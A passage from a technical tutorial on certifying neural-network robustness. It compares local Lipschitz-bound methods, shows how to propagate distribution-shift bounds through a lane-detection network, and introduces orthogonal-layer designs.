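5. Choose the layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program, which involves only the weights of this layer and the next. It minimises the bound that would hold if the network ended after the next layer's weights.
6. Compute the new M from the slope limits and multipliers, and return to step 2.

After the last hidden layer, the bound on L is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. The slope limits depend on Lipschitz constants, which in turn depend on slope limits, but the reasoning is not circular because the first layer's ranges need no slope limits and each later layer uses only limits the method has already established.

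In the two-neuron example, step 4 gives slope limits of 0 and 1 for the first neuron and 0 and 0 for the second. With multipliers of 2 and 200, M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 200, and the bound is √(1 + 9/200) ≈ 1.02. A larger second multiplier would bring the bound closer to 1, but very large multipliers make the solver unstable, so Xu and Sivaranjani set the multiplier for each fixed-slope neuron to 100 times the average of the other multipliers.

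The method has three variants. Acc uses one multiplier per neuron. Fast uses one per layer, which leaves only two unknowns in each semidefinite program. CF also uses one per layer but calculates it with a formula instead of a solver. In the example, the best single multiplier gives a bound of 2.1 and the formula gives 2.3. CF also replaces every positive lower slope limit with zero, so it cannot use the fact that a neuron is always on.

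The same calculation can bound part of a network. For a single output, it keeps only that output's row of the last weight matrix, as step 2 does for a single neuron. A network that estimates both offset and heading can therefore have a separate constant for each. For a run of layers, the calculation keeps only the weights between the chosen layers. It can also cover only some of the inputs, but that bound holds only if the other inputs stay the same.

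Some of the slope formulas printed in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* do not agree with the general rule in step 4. For ReLU, the paper gives limits of 0 and 1 for every range, which is valid but loses the benefit of restricting the inputs to a region. For tanh, the upper limit is too low when the range contains zero. On the range from −1 to 2, for example, it is 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. For ELU, which equals γ(eᵛ − 1) for negative v, the lower limit is γ, although the slope there is γeᵛ, which is smaller. With the usual γ = 1, these limits would make every ELU neuron linear, and Acc and Fast would give identical bounds. The two bounds differ widely in the experiments, so the software probably follows the general rule. Anyone who writes their own version should also follow it, since limits that are too narrow give false guarantees.

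### How tight the bounds are

Xu and Sivaranjani first tested random networks with five inputs, two outputs and an input ball of radius 1. The smaller networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 ReLU neurons, and the larger ones had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 ELU neurons. Four of the networks show how much the results vary:

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP (global) | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
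| 15 layers of 10 | 1,530 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 28.0 | 66.3 |
| 25 layers of 60 | 106,596 | 7.9 | 0.002 | 26.9 | 206 |
| 60 layers of 100 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 5,743 | 6,496 | 13,917 | 2.2 million |
| 60 layers of 120 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 360 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 329 | 116,706 |

For the larger networks, they applied LipSDP to pieces of ten layers and multiplied the results.

Acc was sometimes thousands of times tighter than LipSDP, but on 11 of the 20 smaller networks it was looser, by a factor of up to 5.5. The paper's summary, that Acc matches or improves on LipSDP, is therefore too favourable. LipSDP chooses all multipliers together, whereas Acc fixes each layer's multipliers before reaching the later layers. Fixing them early can loosen the bound by more than the local information tightens it. It also explains how Fast could give a tighter bound than Acc on the 15-layer network.

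The extreme differences probably come from feedback between the layers. Narrow ranges in early layers fix many slopes, which keeps the ranges in later layers narrow. If the ranges widen in early layers, the slopes of most neurons are no longer fixed, and the bound returns to roughly the global level.

The speed advantage is more consistent. On the network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, LipSDP took 417 seconds, Acc 36, Fast 34 and CF 0.3. On the network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, LipSDP took 1,395 seconds on three parallel workers, while Acc took 928, Fast 369 and CF 3.

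In a second experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius for a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons. Its product bound is 3.1 × 10¹⁰, and the norm of its Jacobian at the centre of the ball is 0.0015:

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 21 million |
| 1 | 940,000 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| 1/5 | 85,000 | 660,000 | 12 million |
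| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 68,000 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 million |
| 1/625 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 1.3 million |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 600,000 |

At the smallest radius, Acc and Fast match the Jacobian norm at the centre to the precision shown. That norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so both are exact to that precision. CF stays hundreds of millions of times too high, probably because it discards the lower slope limits. The Acc bound rises slightly as the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625, although the true constant cannot be higher on a smaller region. The engineer can keep the lower value, since a bound for the larger ball also holds on the smaller ball inside it.

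### Bounding the Jacobian directly

Other methods bound the entries of the Jacobian over the region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for the maximum norm, where the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Jacobian. The method first bounds every pre-activation on the region. It then builds the Jacobian from the last layer backwards, multiplying by each layer's slopes and then by its weights, and tracks upper and lower bounds on the entries at each step.

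Undecided neurons make this difficult because their slope can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an entry J of the partly built Jacobian lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the next step multiplies it by such a slope. RecurJac, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the fact that the product also lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound the product by linear functions of J. Their upper bound is (J + 1.5)/2, which is 0 for J = −1.5 and 0.75 for J = 0. They prove that no other linear bound is tighter. Because the bounds still depend on J, terms with opposite signs can cancel in later steps.

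Branch and bound can tighten the result further. The method selects an undecided neuron, computes one bound with the neuron on and another with it off, and keeps the larger. It then repeats this for whichever case has the loosest bound. On a three-layer network for MNIST digits, a minute of branching lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. On a convolutional network for the same digits, it lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459.

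Exact methods continue until no uncertainty remains. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, represents each undecided neuron by a binary variable and solves a mixed-integer program. LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, combines branch and bound with simpler interval bounds. Running time depends on the region, because only undecided neurons need a variable or a branch. Shi and colleagues ran LipMIP on a network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. It took 8 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 404 seconds at 0.05. At a radius of 0.1 it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound, 103, was worse than the product bound of 33.

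| Method | Result | Norm | Scale in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound | Euclidean | 70 layers of 120 neurons with 5 inputs; 4-layer MNIST network |
| RecurJac | Upper bound | Any | 4-layer convolutional MNIST network in its original software |
| Shi and colleagues | Upper bound | Maximum | 6-layer convolutional network for small photographs |
| LipMIP | Exact if it finishes | Maximum or sum of absolute values | Tens of neurons |
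| LipBaB | Exact if it finishes | Any p-norm | 3-layer MNIST network, without finishing |

These methods use different norms, so their numbers cannot be compared directly to choose between them. According to Shi and colleagues, linear bound propagation suits the maximum norm because it bounds each neuron separately, but it may be much looser for the Euclidean norm. An engineer who measures distribution shift in the Euclidean norm would therefore start with ECLipsE-Gen-Local.

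### Steep gradients found by search

Taking the largest Jacobian norm over many points takes much less computation. Luo and colleagues describe a version that starts at one input and follows the gradient towards inputs where the network is steeper. Both methods, like the searches by Scaman and Virmaux, give only a lower bound on the constant.

In the two-neuron example with radius 2, the slope is 4 only for x between 2 and 2.5, an eighth of the interval. Ten random points all miss this part 26% of the time, and the estimate is then at most 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the steepest part can be a far smaller share of the region. Following the gradient of the Jacobian's norm does not help with ReLU networks, because their Jacobian is constant on each linear piece and that gradient is zero. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the network is twice differentiable.

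Gradient search is still useful for checking the certified methods. If it finds a Jacobian norm above a supposed upper bound, the software that computed the bound has an error. If the largest norm it finds is close to the bound, a better method could not lower the bound much.

### Regions large enough for real images

The MNIST experiment in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* shows how soon the benefit disappears for a trained network. The network has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani used Fast to compute bounds around 20 images. The middle column gives the uniform change in brightness that moves an image by the radius, in steps on the scale from 0 to 255:

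| Radius | Brightness change | Bounds for the 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.04 steps | 14.6 to 21.1 |
| 1/64 | 0.14 steps | 37.4 to 44.7 |
| 1/16 | 0.57 steps | 69.2 to 74.4 |
| 1/8 | 1.1 steps | 78.5 to 78.6 |
| 1/2 | 4.6 steps | 78.7 |

At a radius of 1/8, the bounds for all 20 images are already close to their values at 1/2. The lane network has to tolerate a slight brightening of 0.02 per pixel value, and the same change moves an MNIST image by 0.56. On a ball large enough to include this change, the local bound is therefore practically no tighter than the global one.

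The practical gain at small radii was modest too. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a second network of the same size to have small gradients, then calculated the guaranteed distance an image can move without its classification changing. This distance was 6.1 times as large with the local bounds as with the product bound. The bounds at radius 1/2 alone gave a factor of 3.9, so most of the improvement did not come from smaller regions. The guaranteed distance averaged 0.012, equivalent to changing every pixel's brightness by a ninth of a step.

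Shi and colleagues found a similar loss in the maximum norm. For the network with 16 inputs, their bound with branching was 15.5 at a radius of 0.01, 16.3 at 0.1 and 32.7 at 0.2. The product bound was 33.0, and the global LipSDP bound, converted to the maximum norm, was 27.3. At a radius of 0.2, the local method therefore gave a worse bound than LipSDP, which did not use the region.

For larger images, the Euclidean ball itself is part of the problem. Suppose each neuron in the lane network's first layer receives a patch of 3 by 3 color pixels, or 27 numbers. Changing all of them from 0 to 1 moves the image by only √27 ≈ 5.2. The slight brightening of a 224-by-224 image needs a ball of radius 7.8, which is large enough to include every possible version of that patch. The neuron's range over the ball is then as wide as its range over all images, so no method can use the region to fix the neuron's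 slope at a single value.

A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.02 also contains the brightening and restricts the first layer far more. If the neuron's 27 weights are each 0.2 or −0.2, its pre-activation can change by at most 0.02 × 27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11. Many neurons could then stay on or stay off throughout the ball. For this shift, a maximum-norm constant of up to 25 metres per unit would keep every change in the reading within 0.5 m.

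Such a ball still covers only slightly altered versions of one image. When the car moves sideways, white lane markings replace dark asphalt in parts of the image, and some pixel values change by most of their range. Any maximum-norm ball that contains the images from before and after the move has a radius of at least half that change, perhaps 0.3 or 0.4. In the Euclidean norm, two 224-by-224 color images are 39 apart if all their pixel values differ by 0.1. A single ball around a realistic set of road images would leave most neurons undecided.

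Many small balls, one around each test image, avoid this problem but do not form a convex region. Their constants do not limit the difference between outputs for images in different balls. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for all x up to 0 and 1 for all x from 1 upwards. It is flat on the interval from −1 to 0 and on the interval from 1 to 2, so its local constant is zero on each, yet its values on the two intervals differ by 1. (Whether separate balls are enough for a Wasserstein guarantee depends on where the mass can move.)

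The largest image network in these experiments has four convolutional and two fully connected layers and classifies 64-by-64-pixel photographs from TinyImageNet. Shi and colleagues bounded its constant on a small maximum-norm ball around each of 100 test images. Their bounds averaged 25,096, compared with 714,189 for RecurJac and 87 million for the product bound. These constants apply to class scores, so an engineer cannot compare them directly with a limit in metres. If the ball includes a brightness change of one step, the bound of 25,096 still allows a score to change by 98.

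Each image took 137 seconds on average, so 10,000 test images would take about 16 days. A 224-by-224 image has about 12 times as many pixels as one of these, and practical perception networks are often much deeper. Shi and colleagues report that their method still has difficulty with networks that have tens of convolutional layers.

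## Using a local constant when probability mass can leave the region

A W_p ball with finite p contains distributions that have a little mass arbitrarily far away, so a local constant alone cannot replace L in the propagation inequality. A valid bound also needs either an assumption about the shift or a global limit on the outputs.

### How escaping mass defeats a local constant

Let f(x) = 100 · max(|x| − 1, 0). It is zero on the interval from −1 to 1 and has slope ±100 outside it. Its local constant on the interval is 0 and its global constant is 100. Suppose P has all its mass at 0, so every output in testing is 0.

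A distribution Q in the W_1 ball of radius ε can leave most of the mass at 0 and move a share m to the point ε/m. The average distance travelled is then exactly ε. If m is below ε, the moved mass lands outside the interval, and the average output rises to 100(ε − m). For ε = 0.1:

| Share moved | Destination | Output there | W_1 distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 900 | 9 |
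| 0.1% | 100 | 9,900 | 9.9 |

As the share shrinks, the output distance approaches 100ε = 10, the bound from the global constant, whereas the local constant would have given a bound of 0.

Other finite orders have the same problem. Under W_p, a share m of the mass can move a distance of ε/m^(1/p). The W_p distance between the outputs is then 100(ε − m^(1/p)), which approaches 100ε as m goes to 0. For W_∞ with ε below 1, no mass can leave the flat interval, so the output distance is 0.

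### Keeping all the mass in the region

If P and Q both have all their mass in a region S, any coupling of them pairs only points in S. The propagation inequality then holds with a constant L_S that is valid for all pairs of points in S, and the output radius is L_S · ε. If L_S comes from a bound on the Jacobian, S should be convex.

The assumption about Q needs a justification. If the region is the set of all possible images, the range of pixel values is enough to justify it, but the constant on that set is hardly lower than the global one. For a smaller region, the engineer has to argue that no camera will ever produce an image outside it.

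An engineer can also enforce the assumption by adding a step that replaces every input outside S with the nearest point of S. If S is convex, this step never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs. The combined module therefore has a global constant of at most L_S, and the ordinary inequality applies to every Q.

In the example, clipping inputs to [−1, 1] makes the guarantee valid, but the module then returns 0 for every input, even where the right answer was 900. Clipping is also practical only for simple shapes such as balls and boxes. Nobody has a formula for the nearest realistic road image, and a ball large enough to contain all the realistic ones leaves the activation states of most neurons undetermined.

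### Limiting every move

Under W_∞, local Lipschitz constants around the individual test images are enough to bound how far the outputs move. Suppose P puts equal weight on N test images c₁, …, c_N, and L_k is a Lipschitz constant for the network on the ball of radius ε around c_k. Every Q within W_∞ distance ε of P keeps the mass from c_k inside that ball, so the corresponding outputs move by at most L_k · ε, regardless of how the network behaves between the balls.

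The average output distance is then at most ε times the average of the L_k, which can be far below the largest L_k. If the constant is 0.01 metres per unit for 99% of the images and 0.5 for the rest, the average is 0.0149. For the slight brightening of a 224-by-224 image, where ε is 7.8, the average gives a W_1 output radius of 0.12 m. The largest constant would give 3.9 m, more than the full range of the readings.

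A finite set of test images is a poor centre for a W_∞ ball, because a small surplus of daytime images puts it far from P. To bound a failure probability, the engineer can instead treat the test images as random draws from P. The argument assumes that every image in use is an altered version of some draw from P, at most ε away and with the same true offset. For each test image, the engineer checks that the error is below 0.5 m and that the reading provably changes by at most 0.5 m within distance ε of the image. An image in use can have an error of 1 m or more only if its original fails this check. If 10,000 independent test images all pass, the probability of such an error in use is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

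This check requires a local constant of at most 0.064 in each ball, the same as the global limit for W_∞. Images that fail the check only add to the estimated failure probability, so a few steep regions do not invalidate the guarantee. However, the argument assumes that no image moves farther than ε, and a single burst of glare can violate that assumption.

### Bounding the tail separately

If some mass can leave the region, the engineer can bound its contribution using the range of the outputs. Suppose that P and Q each put at most τ outside S, and that no two outputs are more than D apart. Take the optimal coupling of P and Q. Pairs with both members in S contribute at most L_S^p · ε^p to the average p-th power of the output distance. The other pairs have a total probability of at most 2τ, because either member can lie outside, and each contributes at most D^p. Therefore

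W_p(f#P, f#Q)^p ≤ L_S^p · ε^p + 2τ · D^p.

For the lane network, let L_S = 0.01 metres per unit, ε = 7.8 and D = 3.5 m:

| Share outside S (τ) | W_1 output radius | W_2 output radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 m | 0.078 m |
| 0.01% | 0.079 m | 0.092 m |
| 0.1% | 0.085 m | 0.175 m |
| 1% | 0.148 m | 0.501 m |

The W_2 radius is much more sensitive to the tail because it depends on √τ. At τ = 0.1%, the images outside S already account for most of the radius.

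An engineer who has recordings from the new road can estimate τ as the share of images that fall outside S. This requires no labels, so nobody has to measure the car's true position. Without such recordings, τ is an assumption about Q in addition to the radius.

### Replacing the constant with a curve

The modulus of continuity, ω(s), is the largest output change between any two inputs at most s apart. For every pair in a coupling, the output distance is at most ω(‖x − y‖). The average of ω(‖x − y‖) can exceed ω at the average distance, because a few long moves may matter more than many short ones. The concave majorant ω̂ removes this difficulty. It is the smallest function that lies on or above ω and never curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average, so

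W_1(f#P, f#Q) ≤ average of ω̂(‖x − y‖) ≤ ω̂(ε).

The bound ω̂(ε) also holds for every other finite p. If a line a + bs with non-negative a and b lies above ω, Minkowski's inequality gives W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ a + bε. The smallest bound over all such lines is ω̂(ε).

If the outputs lie in a set of diameter D, the modulus of continuity ω and its concave majorant ω̂ never exceed D. The bound ω̂(ε) therefore stays at or below D, while the Lipschitz bound Lε keeps growing with ε. The method also doesn't require a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the square root function has modulus √ε, which is already concave, so the bound is √ε.

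On a convex set of inputs, ω̂(ε) is at most 2ω(ε). The line segment between two inputs a distance t apart can be divided into at most 1 + t/ε pieces no longer than ε, and the output changes by at most ω(ε) along each piece. So ω(t) is at most ω(ε) · (1 + t/ε). This bound is linear in t, so it also bounds ω̂(t), and it equals 2ω(ε) at t = ε. For example, if any two images within 7.8 of each other give readings at most 0.1 m apart, a W_p shift of 7.8 moves the output distribution by at most 0.2 m for every finite p, and by at most 0.1 m for W_∞.

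That factor of two is a minor drawback of allowing mass to leave the region. The larger drawback is that ω includes pairs of inputs far from any test image. For the function that is flat between −1 and 1, ω(s) is 100s because both inputs can lie outside the interval, so the bound is no better than the global one.

### Anchoring the bound at the test points

Every pair in the coupling includes a test point c from P, so it is enough to bound ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ for each c and every possible input x. How steeply f changes between two inputs that are both far from the test points does not matter.

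Suppose we cap the outputs of the example function at 10, which it reaches at x = 1.1. The output then differs from its value at the test point 0 by at most 10/1.1 ≈ 9.1 times the distance from 0. The W_1 output radius is therefore at most (10/1.1)ε ≈ 9.1ε, compared with 100ε from the global constant. This bound is exact for ε up to 1.1, because Q can place a share ε/1.1 of its mass at 1.1 and leave the rest at 0.

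Let L_c be a local Lipschitz constant for f on the ball of radius δ around c, and let D_c be the greatest distance between f(c) and any other output. Inside the ball, the output differs from f(c) by at most L_c‖x − c‖. Outside it, the difference is at most D_c, which is less than (D_c/δ)‖x − c‖ because ‖x − c‖ > δ. The difference is therefore at most max(L_c, D_c/δ)‖x − c‖ for all x.

For camera images, the second number, D_c/δ, is usually the problem. If the car is centred and readings lie between −1.75 and 1.75 m, then D_c is 1.75 m. With a ball of radius δ = 7.8, D_c/δ is 0.22 metres per unit, so a shift of 7.8 gives an output radius of 1.75 m even if the network's output is constant inside the ball. The guarantee against failures needed a W_2 output radius of 0.05 m, which requires δ to be at least 273. The corresponding W_1 radius of 0.005 m would require a δ of at least 2,730, but no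 two images are more than 388 apart. On regions this large, current methods give local bounds that are practically as loose as global ones.

### The theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues

The method by Figueiredo and colleagues, which gave a smaller bound than the Lipschitz constant for the sigmoid, is a general version of the anchored bound. Its numbers α_k and β_k satisfy ‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^p ≤ α_k‖x − c_k‖^p + β_k for each location c_k. If P is not a finite set of points, the method first replaces it with one:

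1. Divide the input space into regions R₁, …, R_N and choose a location c_k for each.
2. Quantize P by moving all the mass in R_k to c_k. The new distribution P̂ puts the probability π_k = P(R_k) on c_k.
3. Calculate q, the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance that the mass travels in step 2. The W_p distance between P and P̂ is at most q.

Every Q in the ball of radius ε around P then satisfies

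W_p(f#Q, f#P̂) ≤ (α_max · (ε + q)^p + Σ π_k β_k)^(1/p),

where α_max is the largest α_k. The centre of the output ball is f#P̂, which takes only N evaluations of f.

The original proof uses duality, but a coupling argument gives the same result. By the triangle inequality, Q lies within ε + q of P̂. The optimal coupling of the two pairs points x from Q with locations c_k, and the inequality for α_k and β_k applies to each pair. The average of α_k‖x − c_k‖^p over these pairs is at most α_max · (ε + q)^p. Each c_k appears with probability π_k, so the β_k terms add Σ π_k β_k to the bound.

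α_k and β_k must be valid on the whole input space, not just R_k, because Q can send mass from c_k to any other point. If P is known and there is no shift, mass moves only within its own region, so they only need to be valid there. The difference can be large, as in an example from Figueiredo and colleagues where a linear map doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. If P has all its mass at the origin and quantization moves it by q along the second axis, the output moves by 0.1q. The theorem for uncertain distributions gives a bound of 2q even as ε approaches zero, because it does not use the direction of the move.

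### Choosing α and β

For the sigmoid and the location 5, Figueiredo and colleagues list three valid pairs for p = 2. A fourth uses only the fact that the output never moves by more than 0.993. If P has all its mass at 5, these pairs give the following bounds:

| α | β | Bound for ε = 1 | ε = 7 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25² (global constant) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 5.00 |
| 0.13² | 0 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 2.60 |
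| 0.09² | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0.987 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A larger β becomes the better choice as the radius grows. The mixed pair in the third row is the best of the four only for radii between about 6.7 and 8.5.

Searching over all pairs at every location is intractable, so the published algorithm considers only pairs in which α or β is zero. It starts with β_k = 0 everywhere and sorts the locations by α_k. It then sets the largest α_k to zero, uses the corresponding β_k instead, and recalculates the bound, repeating this for the next location until the bound stops falling. For the earlier example with 99% of the mass at 5 and 1% at 0, the best bound is 0.025 at ε = 0.1, where replacing any α raises the bound. At ε = 1 it is 0.14, with α replaced only at the steep point, and at ε = 10 it is 0.99, with α replaced at both points.

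The algorithm as printed needs three corrections. Its starting value, α_max · (ε + q), omits the p-th root of α_max. In the two-point example with ε = 0.1, the algorithm therefore returns 0.006 as its final bound. But moving the 1% of mass from 0 to 1 keeps the distribution within the ball and shifts the output distribution by 0.023, so the guarantee would be false.

The stopping rule can also end the search too early. If two locations have the same largest α_k, replacing only one of them adds its β_k without lowering α_max. Calculating the bound after every replacement and keeping the smallest value avoids this and requires little extra computation.

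The third problem is that the method can underestimate the change in a function with several outputs. It finds a lower and an upper bound on the change in each output, puts the lower bounds in one vector and the upper bounds in another, and takes the length of the longer vector as the largest possible change. For f(x) = (−x, x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with changes measured from x = 0, the vectors are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the method gives 1. But the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 are √2 apart. Taking the larger absolute value of the two bounds for each output before calculating the length gives a valid bound.

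### Comparison with the global constant

Figueiredo and colleagues compared their bound with the Lipschitz bound for W_2 shifts with radii from 0 to more than 4. They used 100 locations for functions with up to three inputs and 1,000 for the others. For the nonlinear functions, their bound was consistently and substantially smaller.

The functions with bounded outputs were a ten-dimensional neural-network layer, a clipped linear map and Mountain Car, a control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Their bounds levelled off once the radius was large enough, while the Lipschitz bounds kept rising. The bound for Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed while turning, did not level off. The car's position is unbounded, and its Lipschitz constant is 2, so the ball can double in size in one step.

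The network layer has ten inputs, but only the first matters much. The layer multiplies it by 3 and each of the others by at most 0.03, then applies an activation function to each product. With a sigmoid, the Lipschitz constant is 0.75, so a total radius ε + q of 4 gives a Lipschitz bound of 3.0. Using only the output range gives a bound of about 1.6, because all ten outputs could move by 0.5.

A mixed pair would give a much tighter bound here. The first output can move by at most about 0.5 from its value under P, and the other nine together by at most 0.0075 per unit of distance. With β = 0.25 and α = 0.0075², the bound is about 0.5. The algorithm does not consider this pair because neither number is zero. The algorithm's advantage over the Lipschitz bound could be larger than the experiment showed, but an experiment with one influential input is weak evidence about networks that depend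 on thousands of pixels.

The number of locations needed is also an obstacle in high dimensions. For a clipped linear map with four inputs and no shift, 1,000 locations gave a bound of 0.21 when Figueiredo and colleagues placed them where P has most of its mass, and 0.62 on a uniform grid. By their formula, the number of grid points that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. For ten inputs between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ points.

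With a finite set of test images, q is zero, but finding α_k and β_k by partitioning the space of all possible images is still impractical. Combining a local constant with the output range avoids the partition but gives useful values only for very large balls.

### Using a higher order for the inputs than for the outputs

Some functions are steep only in regions that little probability mass can reach. Ernst and colleagues account for this in a bound for locally Lipschitz functions. The bound uses the W_2p distance between the input distributions but controls only the W_p distance between the output distributions.

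The idea is to let the constant depend on the inputs. Suppose a function K satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (K(x) + K(y)) · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the optimal coupling separates the steepness from the distance:

W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ (K_P + K_Q) · W_2p(P, Q).

Here K_P is the 2p-th root of the average of K^(2p) under P, and K_Q is the same quantity under Q.

For the function that is flat between −1 and 1, K can be 0 on the interval and 100 outside it. Let P again have all its mass at 0, and let the W_2 distance between P and Q be at most 0.1. Then Q has at most 1% of its mass outside the interval, so K_Q is at most 100 · √0.01 = 10, and K_P is 0. The W_1 distance between the outputs is therefore at most 10 · 0.1 = 1, whereas the global constant gives a bound of 10. The largest possible distance is 0.25, which occurs when 0.25% of the mass moves to 2.

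The method also works for the exponential function, with K(x) = eˣ/2. For the earlier example of a normal distribution shifted by 1, the bound on W_1 is 5.1 and the true distance is 2.8.

However, K_Q depends on the unknown distribution Q. In the flat example, the input radius was enough to limit K_Q because K never exceeds 100. For the exponential function, every W_2 ball contains distributions for which K_Q is infinite. The engineer must therefore assume a limit on the average of e^(2x) under Q, which restricts rare large inputs much more than a W_2 radius does.

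Figueiredo and colleagues object that the result cannot be applied repeatedly, because each application loses information about the higher moments. A W_p guarantee at a module's output requires a W_{2p} radius at its input, so a W_1 guarantee after three such modules would need a W_8 radius at the start.

### Small moves for most of the mass

A Lévy–Prokhorov ambiguity set with distance ε and share ρ contains every distribution Q that can be coupled with P so that at most a share ρ of the mass moves farther than ε. The earlier assumption that allowed for glare or a dirty lens in 1% of the images describes such a set with ε = 7.8 and ρ = 0.01.

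*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that every distribution in the set arises from P in two steps. First, all the mass moves by at most ε, which is a W_∞ shift. Then a share of at most ρ moves anywhere, which is a total-variation shift of at most ρ. The set is also a ball under a transport cost that is 0 for moves up to ε and 1 for longer moves, so it belongs to the general class of optimal-transport balls that Aolaritei and colleagues use.

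Local constants are enough for Lévy–Prokhorov sets. Suppose the output of the network f changes by at most r whenever an image from P moves by at most ε. For any distribution in the input set, some coupling with P moves at most a share ρ of the mass farther than ε. Applying f to both members of each pair in this coupling gives a coupling of the outputs in which at most a share ρ of the mass moves farther than r. The output distribution therefore lies in a Lévy–Prokhorov set with parameters r and ρ. The share ρ does not grow, and the network's steepness outside the ε-balls around images from P does not affect r.

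The probability of an error of at least 1 m in use is therefore at most the probability of an error of at least 1 m − r in testing, plus ρ. The average error can rise by at most r + ρD, where D is again the output range. For r = 0.078 m, ρ = 0.01 and D = 3.5 m, this is 0.11 m. If the outputs are unbounded, the set does not limit the average error.

A Wasserstein radius can also be converted into these parameters with Markov's inequality. A W_2 shift of 7.8 moves at most 1% of the images farther than 78. To limit the added failure probability to 1%, the local constant must therefore be at most 0.0064 within 78 of each image. The global constant has the same limit, but the network no longer has to satisfy it everywhere. A distance of 78 is still large enough to allow every pixel value to rise by 0.2. For a W_1 shift of the same size, the required distance would be 780, which covers all possible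 images.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues use the sets for conformal prediction, which adds an interval to each prediction. The method scores every labelled example in a calibration set. For the lane network, the score could be the absolute error. If 90% of the calibration errors are at most 0.20 m, the interval extends 0.20 m to each side of the reading. It contains the true offset with about 90% probability, as long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A small correction for the size of the calibration set makes this guarantee exact.

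Under a Lévy–Prokhorov shift, all but a share ρ of the scores move by at most r. To keep 90% coverage with ρ = 0.01, the engineer takes the 91% quantile of the calibration scores and adds r. If that quantile is 0.21 m and r is 0.08 m, the new interval extends 0.29 m to each side. With the old interval, coverage could fall to the share of calibration errors below 0.12 m, minus one percentage point. If that share is 75%, coverage could fall to 74%. Once ρ reaches 0.10, the engineer needs the 100% quantile, and the interval has to allow for the largest possible error.

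These worst cases are exact for the set of score distributions, but the original set of image distributions may not produce all of them. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, ImageNet and iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs with real distribution shifts. They report that the prediction sets kept their coverage and stayed small enough to be useful. This result depends on choosing ε and ρ large enough. Photographs from a new camera site can be far from every calibration image in pixel distance, which would make ρ almost 1. With some labelled images from the new site, an engineer could instead estimate both parameters from the scores, where only a change in the errors counts as a shift.

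## Networks built to have a small constant

Bounds on an already trained network are often loose because each layer stretches some directions far more than others. An engineer can avoid this by building the network from layers that cannot increase distances, meaning each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product bound is then also at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying its output by L gives a network with a constant of at most L, so the engineer can choose the bound before training.

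### Layers that preserve length

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It leaves every length unchanged, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². In the two-neuron network whose product bound was 100 times too large, the two matrices stretched different directions. Orthogonal matrices scale all directions equally, so this mismatch cannot occur. For networks that compute the identity and have no activation functions, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound equals the true constant exactly when each matrix's singular values are all equal.

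A 1-Lipschitz layer can still shrink some directions, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in those directions than the bound allows. If each of 20 layers scales an important direction by 0.9, only about 12% of the signal in that direction remains at the end, while the product bound may still be 1.

### Keeping the weights orthogonal

An orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal after an ordinary training step. Brau and colleagues divide the remedies into penalties, parameterizations and optimization on the manifold of orthogonal matrices.

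Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty to the training loss that is a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so successive steps take 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. But training on the rest of the loss moves the singular values away from 1 again, and repeating the correction until it converges would take too long. If 20 layers each end up with a norm of 1.05, the product bound is 2.65. This bound is still valid, but the engineer learns its value only after training.

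Kuang and colleagues penalize the product bound itself. They raise the penalty's weight when the bound exceeds a target, lower it otherwise, and keep only versions of the network that meet the target. ul Abdeen and colleagues train under the LipSDP condition instead, but the time per solver step grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

A parameterization guarantees the constant throughout training. The optimiser changes a matrix θ freely, and the layer uses a matrix W that a fixed formula computes from θ. The Cayley map, for example, works as follows:

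1. Form A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A.
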